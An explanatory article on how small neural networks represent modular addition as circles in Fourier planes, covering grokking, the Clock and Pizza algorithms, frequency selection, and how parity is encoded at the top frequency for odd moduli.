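# How neural networks represent modular arithmetic and share circuitry across tasks

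## What does it mean for a network to hold a remainder as a direction?

Modular arithmetic is the arithmetic of remainders. Counting restarts from 0 at a fixed number P, called the modulus, so the only numbers used are 0 to P − 1. On a clock face, P = 12, so five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock, because 8 + 5 = 13, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. Days of the week follow the same rule with P = 7, where 5 + 4 = 2 because 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. Parity, whether an integer is even or odd, is the case P = 2.

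Researchers use modular arithmetic to study how neural networks compute because the whole task fits into a table of P × P sums. They can train a small network on part of the table, test it on the rest, and then search its weights for the method it has found. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) likens such networks to the fruit flies of neuroscience. Researchers have repeatedly found that these networks place the numbers on circles and add them by combining angles. Understanding a circle inside a network requires a rough idea of the network's parts.

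### The parts of a small transformer

The setting comes from *Grokking* (2022), in which Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI trained a transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) to fill in c in equations of the form a ∘ b = c, where ∘ stands for some operation. With P = 97, addition gives 9,409 such equations. Each number was a separate token, an abstract symbol with no digits or size, so nothing in the input showed that 4 comes after 3. Any order among the numbers that later appears in such a network must therefore come from training on the equations.

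Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied an even smaller case, a one-layer transformer with P = 113, and its dimensions are convenient for following an input such as "a + b =" from start to finish. (Their own input left out the plus sign, since the network had only one operation to learn.)

The embedding is a table that gives every token a list of 128 numbers. The residual stream, a running vector at each token position, starts as this list plus a second one that marks the token's position. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back in, so the stream is the sum of its starting vector and the layer outputs so far.

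Attention moves information from one position to another. At the start, the stream at "=" holds nothing about either number. Attention forms a weighted mix of information from a and b and adds it to the stream at "=". The MLP, or feed-forward layer, then processes each position separately. It maps the vector to 512 hidden units, sets negative values to zero, and maps the result back. A two-layer transformer repeats both steps. Finally, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream at "=" into 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit.

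The residual stream at one position is thus a point in a 128-dimensional space. The individual coordinates have no special meaning, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the network's behaviour. A direction is a unit vector in this space, and its dot product with an activation measures how far the activation lies along it. Rotating both vectors together leaves that dot product unchanged. Several directions together span a subspace, and different layers can communicate through different subspaces of the same stream without interfering with one another.

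### Angles, frequencies and planes

Suppose a network places the numbers 0 to P − 1 evenly around a circle. The number a is at the angle 2πka/P, where the frequency k is the number of full turns the angle makes as a goes from 0 to P. For P = 7 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are a seventh of a turn apart.

| a | Angle, k = 1 | Cosine | Sine | Angle, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0° |
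| 1 | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 | 102.9° |
| 2 | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 | 205.7° |
| 3 | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 | 308.6° |
| 4 | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 | 51.4° |
| 5 | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 | 154.3° |
| 6 | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 | 257.1° |

One direction is generally too few, as the cosine column shows. A direction that carries only the cosine gives 0.62 for both 1 and 6, and −0.22 for both 2 and 5. Adding a second direction for the sine gives each of the seven numbers a different pair of values. The two directions that carry the cosine and sine of one frequency span a Fourier plane. People who speak loosely of a network holding a remainder "as a direction" usually mean this pair of directions.

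At k = 2 the same seven numbers go round twice, and their order on the circle becomes 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. Power and colleagues seem to have seen such a reordered circle when they drew a two-dimensional map of the output weights of a network trained on modular addition. The numbers formed a ring along which each step added 8. For P = 97, a frequency of k = 12 would produce that order, since adding 8 would move a number 8 × 12 = 96 places around the circle, one short of a full turn.

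An odd P has only (P − 1)/2 different nonzero frequencies, because k and P − k give the same circle. Replacing k by P − k turns the angle 2πka/P into 2πa − 2πka/P. Since 2πa is a whole number of turns, the cosine stays the same and the sine changes sign, so the circle is traversed in the opposite direction in the same plane. For P = 7, the frequencies pair off as 1 with 6, 2 with 5 and 3 with 4, which leaves three. For P = 113, there are 56. The frequency k = 0 isn't counted because it is constant and can't tell the numbers apart. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) notes that an even P has one further frequency, P/2, which pairs with itself. Its cosine changes sign each time a increases by 1. For an odd P, the highest frequency, (P − 1)/2, only comes close to this alternation.

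The tool for finding these circles is the discrete Fourier transform. For odd P, any embedding table E, whatever its contents, has an exact expansion

E(a) = c + Σ [cos(2πka/P) · uₖ + sin(2πka/P) · vₖ],

where the sum runs over k = 1 to (P − 1)/2 and c, uₖ and vₖ are vectors in the network's space. One obtains uₖ by multiplying each row E(a) by cos(2πka/P), adding up the rows and scaling the total by 2/P; vₖ comes out in the same way with the sine. Since the expansion always exists, it proves nothing in itself. A table of random numbers has one too, with its weight spread over all frequencies. The discovery lies in how few of the vectors uₖ and vₖ have any appreciable length after training. In the embedding of their network Nanda and colleagues found six frequencies out of 56. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that a transformer trained with P = 97 held 98.5% of its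 embedding's Fourier energy (the squared length) in five frequencies, one of them the constant, where an even spread would put about a tenth there. Networks consisting of an MLP alone were less tidy, at roughly 75%.

Much interpretability work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent features of their input as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which all features are represented as directions, from a weak version, in which some are. They list periodic quantities among the counterexamples to the strong version. For example, language models such as GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction can capture.

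### Grokking and weight decay

Networks develop circles during training. Power and colleagues trained a transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. It answered the training examples almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on unseen examples barely improved before step 100,000 and came close to 100% only around step one million. They named this late generalisation grokking.

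The usual explanation involves weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so that a network keeps large weights only where they reduce its errors enough. Nanda and colleagues divided the training of their network into phases. The network memorised the training sums in the first 1,400 passes through the data, then built up the circular method until about pass 9,400. From then until about pass 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers. Accuracy on unseen sums jumped only in this last phase, after the circles had formed.

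Weight decay does not seem to be necessary for grokking in every architecture, though it speeds the process up and reduces the amount of data needed. Nanda and colleagues could not get their networks to grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. But the million-step run by Power and colleagues used none, and Gromov got two-layer networks to grok using plain gradient descent with no regularisation. Luck matters too. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) counted how often a transformer of about 12,000 parameters grokked over many random starts, and found the outcome fragile and dependent on how much of the table the training data covered. A result from one training run is therefore weaker evidence than the same result from several.

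### Reading a quantity and changing it

Researchers get evidence about what a network represents either by reading its weights and activations without changing them, or by intervening, which means changing an activation during a run and observing the effect on the answer.

Researchers can read a network's activations with the Fourier transform or with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most and needs no labels. They can also use labeled examples to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input, such as whether a is even, from the activations alone. All three methods can miss information that the network represents in terms the researcher didn't expect. Lee and colleagues recall a network trained on the board game Othello, in which linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while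 probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. With remainders, a researcher could similarly miss circles by looking for them in the ordinary order of the numbers when the network has arranged the numbers in a different order.

A successful reading shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Whatever a transformer layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it, so a late activation can contain information the network no longer uses. A sufficiently flexible probe can also compute the information itself. If the stream at "=" contains both a and b, a probe with its own hidden layer may find the parity of a + b even though the network never computes it. In one of the small addition networks, Nanda and colleagues could read six frequencies in the embedding, but only five played a significant part later in the network. Deleting any one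 of those five from the logits sharply raised the network's error, while deleting any other frequency did no harm.

The gap can also be wide in large models. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe for true and false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the activations into thousands of learned features. Removing features that the probe relied on and that also strongly influenced the model's answer flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing an equally large set that the probe relied on but that influenced the answer less flipped about 6%, and removing a random set flipped 1%. These percentages come from one probe in one model and may not apply to others, but the ordering held across five random seeds and on held-out statements.

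This kind of deletion is called ablation. The researcher replaces part of an activation with zeros, its average over many inputs, or noise. If performance collapses, the network needed that part. Ablation cannot show what the part was for, because it only reveals that the network performs worse without it.

An interchange intervention gives a more specific prediction. Take P = 7 and two inputs: a base, 2 + 3, with the answer 5, and a source, 4 + 2, with the answer 6. The researcher runs the network on both, copies the component of the source's activation that lies in the Fourier planes thought to carry the sum, uses it to replace the same component in the base run, and lets that run continue. If the planes carry the sum and the later layers depend on them, the answer should change from 5 to 6. The copy must include every frequency the network relies on, since otherwise some circles would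 represent 6 while others still represented 5. Many papers call this procedure activation patching. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating the two terms as synonyms, but warns that some researchers also use "patching" for ablation.

Steering requires no source input. The researcher moves the activation along chosen directions and checks whether the output changes accordingly. On a circle, rotating the activation by 2πk/P in each plane takes any number a to a + 1. Adding one fixed vector can't do this, because the required change depends on a. In the table above, the step from 0 to 1 changes the cosine by −0.38 and the sine by +0.78, whereas the step from 3 to 4 leaves the cosine unchanged and changes the sine by −0.87.

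If removing either of two properties has the same effect on a network's behaviour, removal experiments can't show which one the network was relying on, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) observes. This weakness of interventions is especially serious when one network performs several tasks. If deleting a direction makes the network fail at two tasks, both tasks need something in that direction, but not necessarily the same thing.

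That difficulty underlies a claim in Yudin's self-published experiment, *Four algorithms in one tiny brain* (2026). Yudin trained one small transformer with P = 149 on four tasks, including addition and parity (here the single bit (a + b) mod 2), and reports that these two share one direction, that of the top frequency, k = 74. To assess this claim, we first need to know how a network encodes addition and parity, much of which we can work out on paper. We then need evidence on whether a network that learns several operations reuses the same directions for them, or whether the tasks merely leave traces in the same place. If it does reuse them, a further question is whether it is still correct to describe the network as a set of separate parts, one for each task.

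## How does a network add two remainders?

On a clock face, adding two numbers means adding two angles. A network that represents a and b on a circle of frequency k therefore needs the angle 2πk(a + b)/P and, from it, a score for every possible answer. But the residual stream holds the cosine and sine of each angle rather than the angle itself, and computing the cosine and sine of the summed angle requires multiplying these values, which a linear map can't do.

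### The steps for 3 + 5 mod 7

The angle between one number and the next on the circle is w = 2πk/P. The embedding gives cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first number, a, and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the second, b. With P = 7 and k = 1, the number 3 is at 154.3°, at the point (−0.90, 0.43), and 5 is at 257.1°, at (−0.22, −0.97).

The network then forms products of these coordinates and combines them as the addition identities of trigonometry prescribe:

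cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 3 and 5, the first line gives 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62 and the second gives −0.10 + 0.88 = 0.78. The point (0.62, 0.78) represents 1, which is the right answer because 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract the 7, because the two angles add up to 411.4°, which is a full turn plus 51.4°, and a full turn doesn't change the cosine or sine.

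It remains to score each candidate answer c, for which a third identity serves:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The right-hand side is the dot product of the point for the sum with the point for c. Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c, this step is linear, and the unembedding can do it. The score reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c equals a + b modulo P. A network with several key frequencies adds up their scores, so the logit for c is the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P) over those frequencies. The same steps work for any operation that becomes addition when the numbers are relabeled, as multiplication does through the discrete logarithm.

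With frequencies 1 and 3, the scores for 3 + 5 mod 7 are as follows.

| Answer c | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 3 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 6 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

The right answer scores 2 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 3 and 6, score about 0.40, a margin of 1.60. With either frequency alone, the right answer still ranks first, but only by 1 − 0.62 = 0.38.

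### Why one circle is too few

The margin is larger because the two circles place different numbers next to the right answer, 1. At k = 1, the numbers 0 and 2 are right beside 1 and score almost as well, but at k = 3 they are nearly opposite it and score −0.90. Doubling the strength of frequency 1 instead would raise its margin only from 0.38 to 0.75, well short of 1.60. Adding the remaining frequency, k = 2, would give the right answer a score of 3 and every wrong answer −0.5. In general, for odd P, using all (P − 1)/2 frequencies with equal weight gives the right answer a lead of exactly P/2 over every other answer.

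With a larger modulus, neighbouring remainders are closer together on a circle. At P = 113, the best wrong answer on any one circle scores 0.9985, about 0.0015 below the right answer. That margin is enough to rank the right answer first, but training also rewards giving it a high probability, which depends on the size of the gaps between logits. A network with one circle would have to multiply its scores by several thousand to give the right answer a probability near 1, and weight decay penalises the large weights this requires.

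Nanda and colleagues illustrate the remedy with their own network's frequencies, which were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full turn of 113. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.990. An answer that is off by 16 scores 0.994 and 0.961 at these two frequencies, but well below zero at frequency 52. If all five cosines have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, which is the one off by 16, scores 2.59. This margin of 2.41 is more than a thousand times the margin from a single frequency.

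### The network in which Nanda and colleagues found the method

They discovered the method by analyzing the one-layer transformer described earlier, which they had trained on 30% of the table. The matrix that maps the MLP's hidden units to the logits had almost all its weight in ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies. Along these directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the hidden units. A weighted sum of the five cosines cos(w(a + b − c)) accounted for 95% of the variation in all the logits.

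They then tested these directions by ablation. They measured the loss, which is lower when the network gives the right answer more probability. Guessing evenly among the 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, and the trained network's loss was 0.00000024. Deleting the ten directions from the hidden units raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing. Keeping only those ten directions halved the trained network's original loss. The rest of the activation was therefore slightly harmful, and was probably left over from memorised sums. Four more networks trained from other random starts behaved the same way. Each had a loss of 6.5 or more without its key frequencies, and a lower loss than its original with only those frequencies.

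How the network multiplies is harder to establish. An attention layer can multiply because the weights with which it mixes information from a and b themselves depend on a and b. In this network, two of the four attention heads (the units that each form one such mix) weighted their inputs by a wave of a single frequency, 35 in one head and 52 in the other, and passed on cosines and sines of the same frequency. Their outputs therefore contain the products the identities require. The other two heads offset each other's waves and only amplified all five circles. By this analysis, attention supplied products at two key frequencies, which leaves those at 14, 41 and 42 to the MLP. Most of the MLP's hidden units kept largely to one frequency each. For 433 of the 512, a formula in the cosines and sines of a single frequency captured over 85% of the variation.

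### Clock and Pizza

If the MLP can produce the products, attention may not be necessary. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with two kinds of one-layer transformer, using P = 59. Model A had attention weights fixed at a constant, so the layer could only add the information from a and b with equal weight. Model B had ordinary attention. Both learned to add and embedded the numbers on circles, but their logits followed different patterns.

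Zhong and colleagues call the procedure with explicit multiplication the Clock. The alternative, which they name the Pizza, starts by averaging the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies inside the circle, in a direction that already contains the sum, because

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2),

and the sines obey the same rule with sin(w(a + b)/2) at the end. The midpoint thus has half the required angle, and its distance from the centre depends on the difference between a and b. It can also fall on the opposite side of the centre, when cos(w(a − b)/2) is negative, so inputs with the same sum lie along a line through the centre, in two facing slices of the pizza. The nonlinear layer then has to double the angle, which removes the ambiguity between the two slices. An operation that resembles taking an absolute value is enough for this. The score that results is

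|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as a and b move apart on the circle.

In the small example, four pairs of remainders add to 1 modulo 7, ignoring order. With frequencies 1 and 3 weighted equally, the Clock gives the right answer the same margin over the best wrong one for all four pairs, while the Pizza's margin varies by a factor of three.

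| Sum | Margin, Clock | Margin, Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.60 | 1.10 |
| 0 + 1 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.60 | 0.51 |

The Pizza algorithm works worst when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. Their midpoint is then the centre, whatever their sum, so the network can't recover the sum from it. An odd modulus has no exactly opposite pairs, but it has nearly opposite ones. This is a second reason a Pizza network needs several frequencies, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one frequency's circle are closer together on another's.

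Zhong and colleagues looked for this dependence on a − b by measuring how much the logit of the right answer varied among pairs with the same difference, relative to its variation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference between a and b accounts for almost all of the variation. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. They also cut the embedding down to a single circle, which lowered Model A's accuracy to 32.8%, with failures at particular values of a − b. With three circles, Model A reached 91.4% and Model B 100%. For each isolated circle of Model A, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

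Model A's embedding held three more circles, in which numbers nearly opposite each other on a main circle were neighbours. These circles contributed little to the final answers and produced only 16.7% accuracy without the main circles, although they looked like a correction for the Pizza's weak spot. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that they were useful early in training and that weight decay later pruned the parts of the network that used them. The extra circles resemble the sixth frequency in Nanda and colleagues' embedding, which the rest of that network barely used.

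### One family of solutions

Two later papers from an overlapping group of researchers argue that the two procedures are closely related, which would mean that networks trained on the same task learn more similar solutions than the contrast suggests. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, trained transformers of both kinds and plain MLPs, with one to four layers. In all of them, the input to each hidden unit in the first layer was very nearly a single wave in a plus a single wave in b, both of the same frequency. Replacing the real inputs to these units with the fitted waves preserved 100% accuracy across many training settings. Explicit terms in a + b appeared only in later layers, mainly in transformers.

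*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, December 2025) restates this finding in terms of shapes. Suppose that a group of hidden units shares one frequency, and that each unit receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′), where the phases φ and φ′ shift the starting points of the waves. The paper proves that the group's inputs fill a disc if the two phases agree in every unit, and form a torus, the surface of a ring, if the phases are unrelated. In the first case, the inputs depend only on cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb), which are the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, doubled. In the second, the group retains both original angles. The inputs therefore don't form the Clock's single circle, on which all pairs with the same sum coincide, in either case.

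To test whether real networks meet its conditions, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the first hidden layer of a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within a frequency group, and the points formed nearly the same disc. The Clock network's units, too, responded most strongly when a was close to b. Only an MLP that received the embeddings of a and b side by side, without adding them first, produced the torus. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

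That conclusion seems right about the first hidden layer but too strong for the whole dispute. Zhong and colleagues measured a large difference between the logits of Models A and B. If both models have a disc in the first hidden layer, the difference either arises later in the network or is one of degree. How similar the networks appear also depends on the level of description. McCracken and colleagues define their common algorithm as taking a modest number of frequencies and building units that respond to groups of neighbouring numbers on each circle. This definition is so broad that any network made of single-frequency units is likely to satisfy it. All four papers agree that the calculation ends with cos(w(a + b − c)) at a few frequencies.

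### How hidden units of one frequency produce the sum

A simple model explains how units that only add waves can yield the cosine of a sum. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analyse a network with a single hidden layer in which each unit receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), squares it, and passes the result to answer c with weight cos(wc + 2φ). Multiplied out, the unit's contribution to the logit of c is proportional to

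cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

The first term in the brackets is the desired score, which doesn't contain φ. The other two terms are errors that change with φ. If many units share a frequency and their phases are spread evenly around the circle, the errors cancel, leaving the desired score. The factor in front of the brackets is a version of the Pizza's dependence on a − b.

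He and colleagues found this arrangement in trained networks. They used P = 23 and 512 hidden units with the usual activation function, ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. After training on the full table, each unit had one frequency, and its output phase was twice its input phase, as the formula requires. Phases within each frequency group were spread almost uniformly, and all 11 available frequencies occurred. ReLU can take the place of squaring because it equals half the input plus half its absolute value. The first term cancels across evenly spread phases, and the absolute value has the same effect as the square. To check this, they replaced ReLU in the trained network with other functions. Every answer was still correct with the absolute value or the square, but accuracy fell to about 4%, the level of guessing among 23 answers, with the plain input or its cube, which change sign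 when the input does.

For the squared version, they also proved that the logits have a main peak at a + b and two smaller peaks, half as high above the background, at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5 mod 7, the smaller peaks would be at 6 and 3. The proof assumes that every frequency has the same number of units, the strengths are equal and the errors cancel in the way described. Trained ReLU networks have been observed, but not proved, to come close to this idealised arrangement.

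### How many frequencies

Nanda and colleagues' network used five of 56 frequencies, while the network of He and colleagues used all 11. McCracken and colleagues traced the difference to network design. An MLP with one hidden layer that receives each number as a list of zeros with a single 1 learns all the frequencies. With a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer, it learns only a handful. McCracken and colleagues list the reason as an open question.

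They do have a theorem about how many are enough. It assumes that every key frequency contributes one cosine of equal strength and that the m frequencies are random draws. The right answer then beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > [2 ln P − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

For P = 113, four frequencies are enough for an even chance of a lead of at least 0.1 per frequency, and for a modulus of a million, twelve are enough. A network can use so few because the sufficient number grows as the logarithm of the modulus. The theorem does not guarantee that training will stop at that number, but in experiments over a wide range of moduli, the number of frequencies in transformers and MLPs closely followed a logarithmic curve.

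More frequencies would still give a larger margin, even with the same number of hidden units. He and colleagues built idealised networks for P = 23 with 128 hidden units of fixed strength and divided the units among different numbers of frequencies. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four and 0.00000003 with eight, and it was lower again with all 11. The handful of frequencies that an embedding-based network learns is therefore enough to solve the task, but it does not give the widest margin.

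### Which frequencies

At the start of training, the random weights of each hidden unit contain a little of every frequency. The frequencies then compete in what He and colleagues describe as a lottery. Each frequency in a unit grows at a rate that depends on its current strength and on how nearly its output phase equals twice its input phase. Growth also speeds up this alignment. The frequency that starts strongest and best aligned soon outgrows the others, and the unit ends up with that one alone. The researchers proved this for the early part of training, with squared activations and very small starting weights. Their theorem assumes that all frequencies start equally strong, so alignment alone determines which one wins. For ReLU, they proved only that a single-frequency unit leaks a little into multiples of its frequency, and that the leakage falls off with the square of the multiple.

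When the network trains on only part of the table, it needs weight decay to remove the extra frequencies from each unit. He and colleagues trained on three quarters of the sums for P = 23. At the end of the memorising phase, each unit already had a leading frequency, but traces of others helped the network fit the training sums. It could answer those sums and their mirror images (5 + 3 where it had trained on 3 + 5) but failed on the rest. Weight decay then shrank the weaker frequencies in every unit while the leading one continued to grow, and the error on unseen sums fell sharply. From about step 10,000, the training error was so small that weight decay caused almost all further change, and the remaining traces of the weaker frequencies slowly disappeared.

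If random starting weights decide the outcome, different runs should end with different frequencies, and they do. Nanda and colleagues trained five networks with P = 113 that differed only in their random seed:

| Network | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

No frequency occurs in more than two of the five, and even the number of frequencies varies from three to five.

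When the modulus P is prime, no frequency is better suited to addition than any other. With P = 7, for example, we can rename every number a as 3a modulo 7, so that 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 6 and 3 becomes 2. The addition table remains correct under the new names because 3a + 3b = 3(a + b), and a wave of frequency 3 in the old names is a wave of frequency 1 in the new ones. For any prime P, a suitable multiplier turns any given frequency into any other. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary tokens, and its starting weights and training sums are chosen at random, so a run and its renamed counterpart are equally likely. Over many runs, each frequency must therefore appear equally often.

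A composite modulus breaks this symmetry because renaming works only with multipliers that share no factor with it. At P = 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers and so depends only on the remainder of a when divided by 6. A wave of frequency 1 distinguishes all 66 numbers, so no renaming can turn one into the other. McCracken and colleagues found that all their architectures learned frequencies of the first kind more often than others at this modulus. They connect this with the Chinese remainder theorem, under which a number's remainders modulo 6 and modulo 11 together determine its remainder modulo 66. A prime modulus allows no such exact division, and each circle only narrows the answer to a group of neighbours.

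The symmetry applies to the top frequency too. Nanda and colleagues list the key frequencies of 32 addition networks with moduli of 53, 109 and 113, including two-layer models and models trained with a different form of regularisation. The top frequency (26, 54 or 56, depending on the modulus) is in none of the lists. If every frequency were equally likely, that would happen about one time in twenty, so the lists don't prove that networks avoid the top frequency, but there is no sign that they prefer it either. Yudin's modulus, 149, is also prime, so a network trained only on addition would be as likely to use k = 74 as any of the other 73 frequencies. If networks trained on several tasks use it more often than that, the reason must lie in one of the other tasks.

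## How is parity encoded in the same frequencies?

If a network trained on several tasks favours the top frequency, parity is the likely cause, because parity depends on how the numbers are labelled. Renaming every a as 3a modulo 7 leaves the addition table correct, but it turns 3, which is odd, into 2, which is even. The symmetry that makes all frequencies equally good for addition therefore does not hold for parity. The frequencies that suit parity best can be calculated by hand, without training a network.

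The bit (a + b) mod 2 is the parity of the ordinary sum a + b, before any wrapping at P. The sign (−1)^a represents the parity of a number a, with +1 for even a and −1 for odd a. Since (−1)^(a+b) = (−1)^a × (−1)^b, a network can solve the task by finding the sign of each input and multiplying the two signs.

### Even and odd moduli

When P is even, the cosine at frequency P/2 is (−1)^a and the sine is always zero, so the Fourier plane shrinks to one direction that carries only parity. On a clock face, with P = 12 and k = 6, all the even hours fall on one point and all the odd hours on the opposite point. McCracken and colleagues give the example of modulus 6, where frequency 3 divides the numbers into {0, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 5}. Wrapping around doesn't change parity, because it subtracts an even P. For example, five hours after eight o'clock is 13, which becomes 1, and both are odd.

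When P is odd, the top frequency can only come close to alternating perfectly in sign. The last number, P − 1, and the next number on the circle, 0, are both even, so they would need the same sign.

McCracken and colleagues describe a similar contrast for frequency 11, which at P = 66 groups the numbers exactly by their remainder modulo 6. At P = 67, no two numbers are equivalent in this way, and a hidden unit's response fades gradually from one number to the next along the circle. They found no meaningful difference in how the exact and approximate units behave in trained networks.

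### The Fourier expansion for odd P

To find how much of (−1)^a lies at frequency k, multiply it by e^(−2πika/P) and average over all a. (The complex exponential packs a cosine and a sine into one number.) The terms form a geometric series with ratio r = −e^(−2πik/P). Because P is odd, r^P = −1, so the series adds up to 2/(1 − r), which is 2/(1 + e^(−2πik/P)). The denominator has size 2|cos(πk/P)|. Dividing by P for the average gives a coefficient of size

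1/(P |cos(πk/P)|).

This grows with k, because πk/P approaches a quarter turn, where the cosine vanishes. Written out in cosines and sines, the whole expansion is

(−1)^a = 1/P + (2/P) Σ [cos(2πka/P) − tan(πk/P) sin(2πka/P)],

where the sum runs over k = 1 to (P − 1)/2. A quick check is a = 0 with P = 7, where every sine is 0 and every cosine is 1. The right-hand side is 1/7 + (2/7) × 3 = 1, as it should be.

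By Parseval's identity, the squared magnitudes of the coefficients sum to the average squared sign, which is 1, so each squared magnitude is a share of parity's total power. The Fourier plane for frequency k contains the coefficients of both k and P − k, so its share is 2/(P² cos²(πk/P)).

| Frequency | Share, P = 7 | Share, P = 149 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest (3 or 74) | 82.4% | 81.1% |
| Next (2 or 73) | 10.5% | 9.0% |
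| Next (1 or 72) | 5.0% | 3.2% |
| k = 71 | – | 1.7% |
| k = 70 | – | 1.0% |
| All others, with the constant | 2.0% | 4.0% |

The single Fourier mode k = 74 only approximates the function (−1)^a, although Yudin writes that parity needs exactly that one mode. It leaves out almost a fifth of the power, and reaching 99% takes the 20 highest of the 74 frequencies. A larger prime wouldn't help, since the top frequency's share approaches 8/π², or about 81%.

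The shares follow this pattern because parity becomes a square wave when every number is halved modulo P, a fact that *Finding Significant Fourier Coefficients* (Galbraith, Laity and Shani, 2016) uses to analyse parity for cryptographers. Halving an odd number modulo P means adding P first and then dividing by 2. For P = 7, the even numbers 0, 2, 4 and 6 become 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the odd numbers 1, 3 and 5 become 4, 5 and 6. Parity is then +1 over the lower half of the range and −1 over the upper half, rather than alternating.

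Square waves consist mainly of frequencies 1, 3, 5 and so on, with power falling off as 1, 1/9, 1/25. Undoing the renaming turns frequency 1 back into the highest frequency, 3 into the second highest and 5 into the third highest. Galbraith and colleagues call a function concentrated if relatively few frequencies can approximate it to any chosen accuracy. Parity is concentrated for every prime modulus, but in their examples it has a single frequency only when the modulus is a power of 2.

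### One axis of the top-frequency plane reads parity

The renaming also gives the order of the numbers on the top-frequency circle. For P = 7 and k = 3, the clockwise order is 0, 2, 4, 6, 1, 3, 5. The even numbers occupy one arc and the odd numbers the other, so a straight line can separate them.

The coordinates confirm this. At k = (P − 1)/2, the angle of a is πa − πa/P, and therefore

cosine coordinate = (−1)^a cos(πa/P)

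sine coordinate = −(−1)^a sin(πa/P).

Since sin(πa/P) is positive for every a from 1 to P − 1, the sine coordinate is positive for odd a and negative for even a, except at a = 0, where it is zero.

| a | Parity | Angle, k = 3 | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | odd | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| 2 | even | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 |
| 3 | odd | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
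| 4 | even | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| 5 | odd | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 6 | even | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |

The cosine doesn't help distinguish even numbers from odd ones. The numbers a and 7 − a have the same cosine, and because 7 is odd, one of them is even and the other odd. The same holds for any odd P and any frequency.

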